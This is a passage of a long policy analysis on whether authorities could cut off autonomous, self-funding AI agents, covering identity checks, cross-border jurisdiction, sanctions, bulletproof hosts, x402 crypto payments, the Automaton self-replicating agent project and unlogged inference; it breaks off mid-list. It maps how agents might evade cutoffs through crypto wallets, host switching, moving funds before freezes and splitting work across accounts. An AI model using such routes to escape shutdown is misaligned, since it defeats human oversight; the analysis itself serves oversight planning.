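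The direct cost of identity checks depends mostly on when they happen. Suppose an automated check of a person's ID document and face costs $1.50, and one in twenty people who sign up becomes a paying customer worth $10 a month in profit. Checking everyone at sign-up then costs $30 per paying customer, or three months' profit. Checking people only when they first pay costs $1.50 per paying customer. For a router with five million developers, checking each one once would cost $7.5 million at that price, plus the cost of staff to handle problems such as blurred photographs and changed names.

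A law could exempt small customers by applying only above a monthly spending limit. At 50 cents per million tokens, an agent that uses 20 million tokens a day spends $10 a day, so a $100 limit would give it ten days before the host had to ask for a name, which is a long time for a program that can copy itself in seconds. The limit would also apply to each account separately unless hosts compared customer records, which would create a privacy problem.

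The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, objected to the 2024 proposal on two grounds, one of which was privacy. The privacy objection is stronger for inference than for servers because roleplay is a major use of open-weight models, and people who write private fiction with a chatbot may not want the company that runs it to have their passport on file. With zero data retention, a leak would reveal who the customers were but not what they wrote. Still, hosts that now hold an email address would hold a copy of an identity document, including small hosts with few security staff.

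ITIF's other ground was effectiveness, and some of the 2021 commenters had the same doubt, predicting that malicious users would be savvy enough to avoid the checks. For agents, the answer varies with how the agent got its account:

- An agent that uses its owner's account would be easier to trace to a person. But the owner's card already allows that in most cases, so the gain is small.
- An agent that opens accounts for itself would meet a real obstacle. It would have to borrow, buy or forge a person's identity, and it would risk exposure each time.
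- An agent that uses a stolen key would notice no difference, since the account's rightful owner has already passed the check.

So the know-your-customer duty would be most effective against agents that support themselves, which were still rare and mostly unsuccessful in early 2026, and least effective against a forgotten agent running on a company account. It would not help anyone find either kind, because a verified name is useful only after a victim or host has noticed the agent and needs to contact the account holder.

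Customers could also leave. Commenters warned in 2021 that the threat of restrictions would send foreign customers to providers outside the United States. Switching was a big step for a company with years of data and software on an American cloud, but a buyer of tokens can do it in a few minutes. An American law meant to make this traffic visible might therefore move some of it to hosts that don't check who their customers are, though the customers who moved would give up some choice and perhaps some speed.

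A better rule than a document check at sign-up would require hosts to keep a working contact for every account above a certain size, and to suspend the account if no person answered a serious complaint within a day or two. That would test whether anybody is in charge now, which a passport scanned last year can't show. The great majority of accounts never draw a complaint, so the rule would barely affect them. An email wouldn't be enough, because the agent may be reading the inbox, and by late 2026 a phone call isn't much better. The host would probably need a fresh face scan from the person who had verified the account, so some customers would still have to hand over their documents. A small business whose owner was in hospital that week would also lose its service.

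## Hosts in different countries and who can order them to stop

A government can require hosts to keep a working contact only if they are within its jurisdiction. A single request can involve four countries, and the authorities in each can act on a different part of its route.

### One request, four countries

Suppose an agent's owner lives in Brazil and buys model access through OpenRouter, a Delaware corporation. OpenRouter picks a host incorporated in Singapore, which runs the model in a data centre near Frankfurt.

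| Country | What is there | What its authorities can order | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | The owner | The owner to cancel the key | It stops, unless it has another key |
| United States | The router | OpenRouter to close the account and hand over records | It loses every host behind that router |
| Singapore | The host company | The host to refuse the agent | It loses one host, if that host can pick it out of the router's traffic |
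| Germany | The machines | The data centre to disconnect or surrender them | It loses service only if the host has no machines elsewhere |

The American order would affect this agent the most, though the German one would have the greatest effect on bystanders. If the agent had a direct account in Singapore, the United States could no longer order a stop to its service, except perhaps through the payment processor.

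Brazilian police who want OpenRouter's records normally have to go through mutual legal assistance, in which one country's authorities gather evidence for another's. Many treaties require the conduct under investigation to be a crime in both countries, and leaving an agent running may not be a crime in either. American investigators can get records from US companies more easily, because the CLOUD Act of 2018 requires those companies to hand over data they control even if the data are on a server in Frankfurt.

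Requests for records can also alert the agent. OpenRouter's *Enterprise Access Agreement* (2026) requires the company to give large customers written notice before disclosing their confidential information to comply with the law, if the law allows it. If the agent reads the account's email, investigators need an order forbidding the notice to avoid alerting it.

### Where the hosts are

OpenRouter gives a country for most of its hosts. Its spring 2026 list has 67 entries, or 59 excluding the anonymous "Stealth" entry and the companies that sell mainly closed models there. The table totals a month of traffic for those 59.

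| Country given | Hosts | Trillion tokens a month | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 6 | 23.0 | 39% |
| United States | 30 | 17.5 | 30% |
| China | 3 | 12.5 | 21% |
| France, Netherlands, Sweden | 3 | 0.9 | 2% |
| Israel, Indonesia | 3 | 0.02 | under 0.1% |
| None | 14 | 4.4 | 7% |

Singapore leads, but all six of its hosts belong to Chinese companies: MiniMax, Zhipu, Alibaba, SiliconFlow, Moonshot AI and ByteDance. Nearly all of the traffic with no country listed went to StepFun, which is based in Shanghai. Chinese-owned hosts therefore handled about 68% of these tokens. There are more American hosts, but they are mostly smaller on OpenRouter, which carries very little of what a company like Fireworks sells.

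LLM Gateway's *AI provider information*, an August 2026 table of 45 providers from a second router, lists the company that signs each provider's contracts. Nine of the providers are headquartered in China, and five of those sign through what appear to be Singapore companies. Moonshot AI's is Novascent Private Limited, and Zhipu's is Jingsheng Hengxing Technology Pte. Ltd. Alibaba signs through Alibaba Cloud US LLC, and DeepSeek through its own company in Hangzhou. Some providers choose the signing company by the customer's location, so customers in other countries may contract with a different one.

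Under these arrangements, Singapore can give orders to the company that signed the contract, while Beijing can pressure the parent company and its staff. Foreign police can also deal more easily with a Singapore company than with one in Hangzhou, though the parent could move its customers to a new company if the old one became a problem.

The location of the machines is much harder to find. LLM Gateway gives no processing region for 41 of the 45 providers. For Alibaba, one of the exceptions, it lists Singapore as the default and Frankfurt, Virginia and Beijing as alternatives. An authority that wanted to seize a host's machines might not know which country's police to ask.

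### American powers

A US court can order an American host or router to hand over records or stop serving a named customer. Sanctions are broader because they apply to every American company at once. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) can add a person or company to its sanctions list without a judge's approval, and from that day Americans may not do business with them.

The US government sanctioned Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge at the International Criminal Court, in 2025. *It sure looks like the Trump administration is weaponizing sanctions* (Whittaker, 2026) describes how she then lost her Amazon account, her credit card and her Microsoft-hosted email. In effect, the sanctions coordinated a cutoff by companies that had no complaint about her.

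Sanctions can also force a foreign host to close. On 26 August 2026, the United States listed Autistici/Inventati, an Italian nonprofit that had provided email and websites to activists since 2001, as a terrorist organisation. The US government accused it of serving violent antifascist groups, which it denies. Autistici/Inventati's *Press Release* (2026) reports that its .org domain had stopped working by 28 August. The American registry that runs .org had not said publicly whether it acted on orders from OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office. The group also lost its payment processor and its bank within a week, and announced its closure eleven days after the listing (Stanciuc, 2026, *Italian hosting collective Autistici/Inventati is shutting down after a US terrorist designation*).

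The bank was Italian, but it said publicly that refusing to freeze the account would have endangered its survival. It also condemned the sanctions as political. When the group shut down, about 16,000 mailboxes went offline. A sanctioned inference host would probably lose its customers just as quickly, including those with no connection to the agent.

The US Treasury sanctions targets by name, but a population of agents may have no owner to name. In 2022, the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, software that obscures the source of crypto payments. A federal appeals court ruled in November 2024 that the parts of the software that nobody could change or control were not property, so the International Emergency Economic Powers Act did not allow the government to block them. Someone defending an ownerless agent might try the same argument. But the agent's account balance and rented server would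 still be property, and the Treasury could sanction a foreign company that kept serving the agent.

Export licensing gives the US government another means of control, mostly over chips and closed models. Export rules generally don't cover published information, so the government can't easily use them to make hosts drop a model whose weights anyone can download. A new statute could require hosts to do so, or the government could ask American hosts to do it voluntarily.

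### European and Chinese powers

In the European Union, the power to make a host drop a customer belongs mainly to national courts and police. The Digital Services Act sets out what an order against illegal content must contain, but the authority to issue one comes from other laws. Since August 2026, a judicial authority in one member state can demand data directly from many kinds of online service established in another. The service has ten days to respond, or eight hours in an emergency. The data may help identify an account, but the demand doesn't require the host to close it.

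The AI Act lets the European Commission tell the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and fine the developer if it refuses. That would work for a closed model, but if hosts have already downloaded an open-weight model, the Commission would need some other power over each host.

EU sanctions bind every company in the Union, but all 27 governments have to agree to them. They can act quickly. The Commission's president announced a ban on the Russian broadcasters RT and Sputnik on 27 February 2022, and it took effect on 2 March, obliging internet providers and platforms across the EU to stop carrying them. That was in the first week of a war, and an agent population would have to look very dangerous for the governments to act as fast again.

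Chinese regulators need less agreement to order a host to stop. Under rules from 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the public in mainland China must report users it finds breaking the law and act against them, ending their service if necessary. Regulators can also suspend a company's business or revoke its permits. In July 2021, they ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing company DiDi's app two days after announcing a security review of the company. They could presumably order hosts to stop just as quickly.

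China's 2023 rules don't apply to services sold only to customers abroad. SiliconFlow, for example, also sells from Singapore through OpenRouter, and OpenRouter's customers don't go through SiliconFlow's face scan. The Chinese government could still order a Chinese company to drop a foreign customer, but it would need a reason to intervene over an agent causing trouble in the United States.

A planned AI law may change hosts' obligations to the Chinese government. 钛媒体's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* reports that the national planning agency promised in July 2026 to speed up the law. On 3 November the agency repeated this and announced safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to 凤凰网's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026). Developers and operators are to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, with transition periods to lighten the burden. If the final law counts hosts as operators,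 a Chinese host that found agents copying themselves might have to report them. None of the measures announced in November deals with customers abroad.

*国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对 共研安全治理标准* (东方财富网, 2026) reports that the same briefing called for countries to coordinate on warnings and responses to incidents. In September, the American and Chinese leaders had agreed to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents. A government could use such a channel to request that accounts at DeepSeek or Moonshot AI be closed, but the other government wouldn't have to act on the request.

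### When a host ignores a foreign request

A host that ignores a letter from foreign police usually breaks no law of its own country. A Chinese host may break the law by answering, because the Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. Closing an account discloses no data, so a Chinese host could more easily agree to close an account than to identify its holder.

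The best evidence on outright refusal comes from "bulletproof" hosts, which rent servers to criminals and promise to ignore complaints. Martin (2026), in *FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering*, describes one called Virtualine, which boasted of the complaints it had ignored. In January 2026, authorities in Germany, Canada and Australia complained about a customer distributing sexual images of children, but Virtualine kept the customer. The FBI seized Virtualine's main domain under a court order that October.

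TRM Labs, a company that traces crypto payments, warned that the loss of a domain doesn't show that the operator has stopped or that customers have lost their servers (Kapko, 2026, *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine*). Seizing a domain is even less effective when the customers are programs, because an agent can keep buying from the same host by changing one address in its settings, provided the host finds a way to send it the new one.

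Sanctions on such hosts have a mixed record:

- The United States, Britain and Australia jointly sanctioned Media Land, a host in St Petersburg, according to Willkie's *United States joins Australia and the United Kingdom to sanction Media Land* (2025). In July 2026, prosecutors unsealed charges against three Russians who allegedly ran it. Сизов (2026), in *США звинувачують російських «куленепробивних» веб-хостерів у кібератаках*, adds that the charges dated from 2024 and that an arrest was unlikely, because Russia rarely extradites its citizens.
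- The United States sanctioned another Russian host, Aeza, in July 2025. VSquare, a Central European investigative outlet, found that Aeza was not on the EU's list and could keep operating in Europe. Qurium, a Swedish nonprofit, told the outlet that after each American listing the infrastructure passes to new companies within days. It named a German firm, Aurologic, as one of the suppliers that keep Aeza connected.
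- First VPN, a service that hid ransomware gangs' locations, didn't survive long enough to be a test of sanctions. European and North American police dismantled it in May 2026, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that the US Treasury sanctioned it in July.

Autistici/Inventati, a nonprofit that had operated openly for 25 years, collapsed in eleven days. It depended on an American registry, a payment processor and an ordinary bank. Hosts built to serve criminals lasted for months or years under pressure. One of them, Virtualine, had few respectable suppliers that could drop it. It took crypto payments, and almost 44% of what it received directly from customers and other identified parties in 2026 came from a Russian drug marketplace.

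Most hosts of open-weight models are vulnerable to US sanctions. They take card payments, rent machines from well-known clouds and sell to businesses that would immediately leave a sanctioned supplier. The US government could probably get one of these hosts to shut off an agent just by credibly threatening sanctions. The threat is weaker against DeepSeek, because it has a large home market and the Chinese government might tell it not to comply.

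Suppliers are also a better target than the Aeza case suggests, at least when the host runs large models. A criminal website runs on almost any cheap server, so its host can move in days. A host of Kimi K3.1 Pro needs at least eighteen expensive chips in one place, and a cloud that rents them out can find out who the tenant is. But the cloud has to be in a country whose authorities will ask for that information. EU sanctions did not require Germany to make Aurologic disconnect Aeza.

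Even cooperative countries can be slow. After the US sanctioned Autistici/Inventati, it asked the Netherlands for help with a server in Amsterdam. CircleID's *Dutch Police Seize Italian Internet Provider’s Server at US Request* reports that police took the server on 13 October, 48 days after the sanctions and more than a month after the group had announced its closure. The police were copying the contents for the US authorities and expected to return the machine, so the request produced evidence but not a shutdown.

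### Will customers drift to permissive countries?

If American hosts start refusing agents or asking for passports, some customers will look for hosts that don't. People already pay bulletproof hosting firms, which ignore the police, and TRM Labs tracks dozens of them. Relays meet a milder form of the same demand.

So far, inference traffic shows little sign of this drift. The hosts that OpenRouter places in Israel and Indonesia handled less than 0.1% of the tokens in the table. LLM Gateway also lists a provider in Kazakhstan, Gonka24, but gives no traffic figures for it. These routers deal openly with large companies, so their data would miss a host that was hiding from the US government. The data show that ordinary customers haven't sought out hosts in lenient countries, but American hosts ask so few questions that customers have had little reason to.

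Traffic has moved towards Chinese companies. Cheap models are a more likely cause than lenient rules, which are unlikely to explain the move given China's identity checks.

Distance is the weakest of the practical limits that are supposed to keep hosts within reach of a few governments. A message takes about a sixth of a second to travel from Frankfurt to Singapore and back, so an agent in Frankfurt that makes a thousand requests a day would wait less than three extra minutes a day if it switched to a host in Singapore.

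Price is a stronger limit. A host pays for its chips whether or not anyone is using them, so one that keeps its machines 10% busy has to charge about five times as much as one that keeps them 50% busy. A host that has driven away its business customers may have many idle machines, and it would also have trouble accepting card payments.

Because foreign hosts depend on American chips, the US government has power over their new supply. Johnson reports that lawmakers see these chips as a key advantage over China, which is building its own chip industry. Refusing a licence under the November export rule can stop a lenient host in Singapore or Malaysia from expanding next year, but it doesn't switch off the chips the host already has. Exporters may also not know which buyers will be lenient.

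These limits work well for the market as a whole. More than 90% of the traffic in the table went to hosts that OpenRouter lists in Singapore, the United States or China. If those three governments agreed on a cutoff, very little of today's capacity would remain outside it. If China declined, DeepSeek alone could take on far more agents than all the small hosts combined. Disagreement between two large governments is therefore a bigger obstacle to shutting off a large population of agents than a haven in Kazakhstan.

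A small population of agents might need only one haven. By the earlier estimates, a thousand agents use 20 billion tokens a day, which costs them $10,000 and occupies 46 chips. A lenient host would earn about $9 an hour per chip, which should cover its costs. If a larger model needs 230 chips for the same agents, the host would earn less than $2 an hour per chip and might have to charge more or lose money. Either way, the agents would have to keep earning $10,000 a day between them, and the host would need a way to collect the money that banks can't easily block.

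## How software agents pay for inference

Most hosts take cards, and a card usually belongs to a person whom a bank has identified. That person gets a monthly statement, so they may notice an agent's charges even on a card they had forgotten.

Cards are also badly suited to very small payments. A request of 20,000 tokens at 50 cents per million costs one cent, far less than the usual fee for processing a card payment. Hosts avoid the problem by selling credit in advance or billing monthly, so somebody has to open an account. Four Pillars, a crypto research firm, argues that the existing system is built for a human customer at every stage, from the identity check to the checkout page.

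A program that holds its own crypto wallet doesn't need such a person. A wallet is essentially a secret number, called a private key, and whoever has the key can authorise payments from an address on a blockchain, a ledger copied across many computers. A program can generate a key in a fraction of a second without asking a bank. If an agent copies itself and its key to another server, both copies can spend the same balance. The host sees an address instead of a name, and there is no cardholder to dispute the charges. But the ledger is public, so anyone who learns an agent's address can look up its payments, which an outsider can't do with a card.

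Agents mostly pay in stablecoins, crypto tokens that an issuer promises to redeem at a fixed value, usually a dollar. The most important one here is USDC, issued by the American company Circle.

### An x402 payment, step by step

x402 is a standard for making a payment as part of an ordinary web request. Coinbase, a large American crypto exchange, launched it in May 2025. It uses a status code, 402 "Payment Required", that the web's designers set aside for future use in 1997 and then left idle, as FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026) recounts. If an agent wants a one-cent answer from a host, the procedure in Coinbase's *x402* works like this:

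1. The agent's program sends its request to the host, with no API key.
2. The host replies with code 402, the price, the crypto tokens it accepts and the address to pay.
3. The program signs an authorisation to move one cent in USDC from its wallet to that address.
4. It sends the request again with the authorisation attached.
5. The host passes the authorisation to a facilitator, a service that checks x402 payments and submits them to the blockchain. The facilitator confirms that the payment is valid.
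6. The host runs the model.
7. The facilitator submits the transfer, pays the network's fee and waits for confirmation.
8. The host returns the answer with a receipt.

The host runs the model before receiving payment. If the transfer fails, the host can withhold the answer, but it has wasted a cent's worth of computing. No person has to approve the payment, although an owner can require it. *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions*, by Allen, Whiteside and colleagues, describes a developer kit in which a single setting determines whether the program asks a person before each payment.

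A fixed price is awkward for inference because nobody knows how long an answer will be until the model has written it. x402 has a variant called "upto", in which the agent authorises a maximum and the host collects only what the answer cost. Hardly anyone was using it by June 2026. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found 11 addresses offering it on Base, Coinbase's blockchain, which together had earned at most $1,040.63.

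Fees are another difficulty. Coinbase charges sellers a tenth of a cent per transaction after the first thousand in a month, which is 10% of the price of a one-cent request. It also offers to combine thousands of small payments into one transaction.

### Sessions and prepaid credit

The payment company Stripe and the blockchain startup Tempo launched a competing standard, the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), in March 2026. Stripe's *MPP* shows almost the same exchange, with a 402 reply followed by a second request that carries the payment. But MPP also accepts cards, and Fortune (2026) reports that Visa wrote the specification for them. An agent that pays by card through MPP again needs a cardholder.

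MPP handles small payments through sessions. According to Tempo's *MPP Sessions*, one blockchain transaction opens a session and another settles it, no matter how many purchases the agent makes in between.

Prepaid credit is simpler still. The host Venice lets a customer sign in with a wallet, add USDC to a balance and start sending requests. According to Venice's *X402*, this requires no account or API key. OpenRouter's *Crypto Payments API* (2024) introduced a way for programs to buy credit at the router with crypto, and advertised it to people who wanted to build agents that pay for their own inference. A prepaid balance gives the seller some leverage, because an agent that loses access may also lose its remaining credit.

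### Who can still refuse

A wallet removes the bank and the cardholder, but several other companies can still block a payment.

The seller can refuse an address just as it can refuse an account. This is weak by itself because the agent can create another address for free. Refusal costs the agent a little more if it has prepaid for credit, and a host that screens the text of requests can recognise the agent whatever address it uses.

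Some agents keep their keys with a wallet company, which can refuse to sign their payments. Privy, one such company, explains in *Block x402 payments to sanctioned addresses* how an app can have Privy's software check each payment against a list of forbidden recipients before signing it. The company warns that such a list misses newly created addresses. No wallet company can block payments from an agent that holds its own key.

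Coinbase's facilitator rejects payments involving sanctioned or high-risk addresses. Such refusals could affect many agents at once, because a few facilitators handle most payments. Ling and colleagues identified 30 facilitators on Base and found that one handled 64% of payments. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) found more concentration over the summer, when twenty wallets funded from a single source submitted nine of every ten payments on Base. Bitquery couldn't establish who owned the wallets. But a host that wants to keep an agent's business can switch facilitators or do without one, since Coinbase's *Facilitator* describes the service as optional.

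Circle has the broadest power to block agents' payments. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) found that 99.6% of the value paid through x402 was in USDC. Circle can blacklist an address so that it cannot send or receive USDC, whichever host, facilitator or wallet company is involved. Its policy is to do this when a law or court order requires it, or when the address threatens the USDC network. The GENIUS Act, a US law of July 2025, will require American stablecoin issuers to have this ability no later than January 2027.

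Circle has used its power to freeze USDC. In 2020, USDC's operators froze $100,000 at one address after a request from law enforcement. In August 2022, Circle froze about $75,000 at addresses linked to Tornado Cash, software that the US Treasury had just sanctioned. Neither freeze involved an AI agent. Under its policy, Circle would probably want a legal order before freezing an agent's wallet just because the agent no longer had an owner.

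An agent can't move a blacklisted balance, but it can keep its money by moving it before the blacklisting. It could also hold other crypto tokens, though it would then have trouble finding hosts that accept them. BIIA's *x402 Foundation Launches Under Linux Foundation With 40 Members* names a competing standard, L402, that uses bitcoin and doesn't depend on Circle or Coinbase, but far fewer businesses have adopted it. TFTC's *95% of Agentic Payment Value Now Flows Above $1, Chainalysis Data Shows* (2026), on a site that favours bitcoin, criticises the fact that every supposedly permissionless x402 payment on Base has to go through two trusted companies, though this helps anyone trying to stop an agent.

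An exchange converts crypto tokens into ordinary money and back. American exchanges must identify their customers and report suspicious activity, so an agent would struggle to open an account at one. But it may never need an account, because it can earn USDC and spend it on inference without using the banking system. The host has to pay rent and wages in dollars, so an exchange has more power over the host than over the agent. A government could use that power by telling exchanges and payment companies to stop converting money for a host that keeps serving a known agent population.

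The x402 Foundation, which maintains the x402 standard, can't refuse anyone, because it sets the message format and no payments pass through it. In July 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that manages open-source projects, announced that Coinbase had finished handing x402 over to the new foundation. Its 40 members included Visa, Mastercard, Google, Amazon Web Services and Stripe, and PYMNTS's *Block Joins Push to Standardize Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that the payments company Block joined in September. The x402 Foundation could add a field that identifies the person responsible for an agent, but this would have no effect unless sellers required it.

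### Following the money

Ordinary payment controls work poorly on these purchases. Hodge points out that x402 payments are too small to trigger the closer checks banks usually make on larger amounts, and too frequent for limits on how often a customer pays to work well. There is also no step where a person reviews the payment and could put it on hold.

The public ledger partly makes up for this. Ling and colleagues grouped wallets by who first funded them, and found operators that had funded hundreds of wallets in identical amounts. An agent that gave each of its copies a wallet and some starting money would leave a similar pattern. Investigators who knew one copy's wallet address might find the others in an afternoon, along with every host they had paid. But companies that manage wallets for thousands of unrelated customers also fund them from one place, so investigators could mistake those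 customers' wallets for an agent's copies.

### How much agents buy

*AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that Chainalysis, a company that tracks crypto payments, counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base by the third quarter of 2026, up from about 1,500 in mid-2025. More than 87% were for less than ten cents. FintecDaily reports that inference was the largest category of purchase, and that American wallets made 88.1% of the inference payments.

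Much of this payment activity is people paying themselves. Ling and colleagues examined 136.7 million payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, between September 2025 and June 2026. In 21% of them, a wallet provably paid itself or a closed group of wallets passed the same dollars around. Another 64% stayed inside a group of linked wallets. Some of those could reflect real sales that a company recorded on its own internal accounts, so the researchers gave a range for genuine trade. It was at most $20.3 million, and only $187,861 demonstrably reached an advertised service.

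Faking payments is cheap because the facilitator covers the network fee. Ling and colleagues calculate that all 136.7 million payments cost about $356,000 in fees, or a quarter of a cent each. Speculation added to the total in late 2025, when much of the volume seemed to Hodge to come from people creating joke crypto tokens.

Hodge also tried to separate payments by agents from those by ordinary scripts. Of $52.7 million in x402 payments on three blockchains since May 2025, $25.6 million looked like commerce. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that appeared to come from agents, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million over sixteen months. In 2026 the agents paid $5,000 to $11,000 a month. That would support between 17 and 37 agents that each spend $10 a day on tokens, or about $300 a month, as in the earlier examples, if they bought nothing else.

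These tests can miss agents that buy inference. Hodge's permissive test looks for payments that average less than a dollar and vary in size, so an agent that adds $20 to a prepaid balance every other day would fail it. The strict test also requires a payer to be on a public register of agents or to pay more than one seller, which would exclude an unregistered agent that buys all its inference from one host. The true amount is therefore probably higher, but it is still tiny compared with the rest of the market. Even if the entire $52.7 million had been spent on tokens at 50 cents per million, it would have bought about three and a half days of OpenRouter's current traffic.

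Bitquery's total for August is much larger, $2.59 billion, because it counted every payment of the same technical type on five blockchains. One service for moving USDC between blockchains accounted for 88% of the money. Bitquery also found one wallet on Base that paid the same seller about three times a second for 52 days, at roughly 0.7 cents a time. The payments came in 183,820 different amounts, as they might if the wallet were buying metered inference. But the seller had spent almost none of the money, so this could also be someone paying themselves.

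People fund most wallets that belong to agents. Grigera Naón describes developers giving an agent an allowance, and reports that about 90% of active wallets received another deposit within 30 days. A developer can stop such an agent by not topping up its wallet. An agent population with no responsible person has to get its money elsewhere.

### The agent's daily budget

The estimate of $10 a day assumes 20 million tokens at 50 cents per million, a price that may be slightly out of date. Kitson reported that the average price per token on Vercel's router has fallen by 23.2%, and the same cut would lower the agent's bill to about $7.70. But part of that fall probably came from customers switching to cheaper models, so $10 is still a reasonable estimate. A server adds about 17 cents a day.

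The price varies far more with the model and the host's discounts. Most of what an agent sends is text it has sent before. If 90% of its tokens are repeats and the host charges a tenth of the normal price for them, a $10 bill drops to $1.90. The same 20 million tokens would cost $40 on a model priced at $2 per million with no discount.

For comparison, Bitquery found that the median seller on Base took $2.50 in the whole of August.

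| Average price per million tokens | Inference per day | How long $2.50 lasts |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $2 | 30 hours |
| $0.38 | $7.70 | 8 hours |
| $0.50 | $10 | 6 hours |
| $2.00 | $40 | 90 minutes |

Advertised services did only slightly better. Ling and colleagues found that, of the 624 sellers in Coinbase's x402 catalogue that had ever received a payment, 97 had taken in at least $100 in total, enough for ten days at $10 a day. Many of the highest earners got their money from wallets linked to their own.

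An agent that earns less than it spends has a limited time left:

days left = balance ÷ (daily cost − daily income)

An agent that costs $10 a day to run and earns $6 a day will use up a $40 balance in ten days. It can last longer by making fewer requests. At one request every 15 minutes, its inference would cost about 96 cents a day, and $40 would pay for inference and its server for five weeks with no income. Waiting for an agent to run out of money is therefore a slow way to stop it, though an agent that makes so few requests can't do much harm in the meantime.

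An agent that wants to spread has to save for its copies as well:

days to fund a copy = starting money ÷ (daily income − daily cost)

An agent that earns $12 a day and spends $10 can fund a copy of itself every 50 days if the copy needs $100 to start. Raising the agent's costs by more than a fifth would make it lose money. Even a partial cutoff could do this, because some hosts would refuse the agent, others would keep its prepaid balance, and the relays still willing to serve it might overcharge. But an agent that earned $40 a day could cover these added costs and still fund a copy every few days.

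### What self-funding agents have earned

There is little public evidence of agents that cover their costs from what they earn. Four Pillars names BANKR, a trading agent that charges other agents for financial transactions, as an agent with real revenue, but a human team runs it as a product. ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day* counts 413,569 jobs that agents have done for one another on Base and about $1 million settled between agents. If both figures describe the same jobs, the average job paid about $2.40, and five a day would cover the example agent's costs. ASPERN lists 1,179 suppliers, so each would have received about $850 in total on average, enough to pay for 85 days of inference.

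Gifts to agents can be worth much more than wages. In 2024, the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posted on social media. That would pay for more than 13 years of inference at $10 a day.

The best-known attempt to make agents pay their own costs is Automaton, an open-source project that the developer Sigil Wen announced on 17 February 2026. CryptoRank quotes Wen's claim to have built the first AI that "earns its existence, self-improves, and replicates without a human". Conway Research, the group behind the project, defines an automaton partly by the rule "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." An agent that earns enough money can create a child agent and fund a wallet for it, after which the child must earn its own money. Bankless' *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* presents this as a way to move the cost of inference from the owner to the agent.

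More than 18,000 agents had registered within days, according to MEXC, a crypto exchange. If they had all used as much inference as the example agent, they would have needed $180,000 a day, but Hodge's estimate for all agents on x402 is at most $11,000 a month, so most of the 18,000 were probably brief experiments. Outsiders also launched a crypto token called CONWAY, which was briefly worth more than $11 million before it fell sharply.

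Wen has published little about what the agents earned. TBPN Digest (2026) found him vague about which ways of making money worked, and suggested that successful agents had reason to keep their methods secret, as human traders do. It expected most attempts to fail and a few to grow. Either secrecy or a lack of profits could explain why Wen has published so little.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, objected to the aim itself. CryptoRank reports that he warned against taking people out of the feedback loop with AI and argued for AI that makes people more capable. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* adds that he thought more autonomy without strong human alignment could increase systemic risk. Unlike an ordinary product, which its customers and owner can correct or switch off, an automaton is accountable only to whoever pays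 it. If fraud is the most profitable activity, the agents that commit it will have the most money to copy themselves.

Automaton was less independent than its slogan suggests, because its agents got their servers, model access and domain names from Conway Cloud. BestHub's *Automaton* describes Conway Cloud as a platform whose customers are AI agents. OKX's *Conway's "Autonomous AI" Experiment* calls the agent's code an open-source "body" with a closed-source "vital system". Conway could therefore have cut off an agent's server and model together, without involving Circle or an exchange. That would have worked until somebody adapted the open-source part to buy from other suppliers.

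## Private, unlogged and uncensored inference services

A crypto wallet can hide who pays for a request. Some services also promise to protect the request itself, and advertise with words such as "private" and "uncensored". Those words cover three separate promises:

| Promise | What backs it | What investigators lose |
|---|---|---|
| The host keeps no record | A contract | The ability to look back |
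| The host can't read the request | Encryption and special hardware | The ability to look at all |
| The host adds no content limits | The host's own choice | Refusals, and the warning they give |

A service can promise to be private, unlogged or uncensored without promising the other two. For example, a hospital might want a host that can't read its requests but still filters out dangerous ones. A host with no content limits might log everything.

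### Keeping no record

Zero data retention is common among ordinary hosts of open-weight models, and routers offer it as a setting. OpenRouter customers can turn it on for a whole account or a single request, which limits them to hosts that promise not to store text. If OpenRouter can't establish a host's policy, it assumes the host stores prompts and trains models on them. It doesn't count text held in memory for prompt caching as stored. OpenRouter won't delete its own activity logs on request, so a record of an account's use remains after the text is gone.

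Customers have to trust a host's claim that it deletes their data. Tangle, a smaller gateway, passes some requests to independent operators who report which supplier they use. Tangle's *Zero Data Retention (ZDR)* explains that the gateway can't check those reports, so it doesn't send requests to these operators when a customer asks for zero retention.

A host can still screen each request before deleting it, but it can't compare requests over time. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. A user asks about a weakness in a company's software, then, in a later conversation, asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A security engineer might ask either question, but together they look more like an attack. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards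 with our customers* adds that attackers may spread their work over several accounts, and that stolen customer credentials are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour.

An agent resends its notes every round, so a single request from an agent breaking into a server may contain the whole history of the break-in. Zero retention therefore hides a lone agent less well than it hides a group that splits a job into harmless-looking parts and uses a different account for each.

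### Running a model the host can't see into

A trusted execution environment, also called an enclave, is hardware that hides the data it processes from the machine's operator and can prove which code it runs. *OTRO* (2026) reports that Nvidia's H100, B200 and RTX Pro 6000 chips support this. Purely mathematical methods can also compute on encrypted data, but they are too slow for interactive use, according to *OTRO*.

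Suppose the shop's email agent sends a customer's complaint to a host that uses enclaves. The exchange would go roughly as Venice AI's *TEE & E2EE Models* describes:

1. The agent's program creates a temporary pair of encryption keys. It sends the host a random number and asks for an attestation, a signed report on the enclave.
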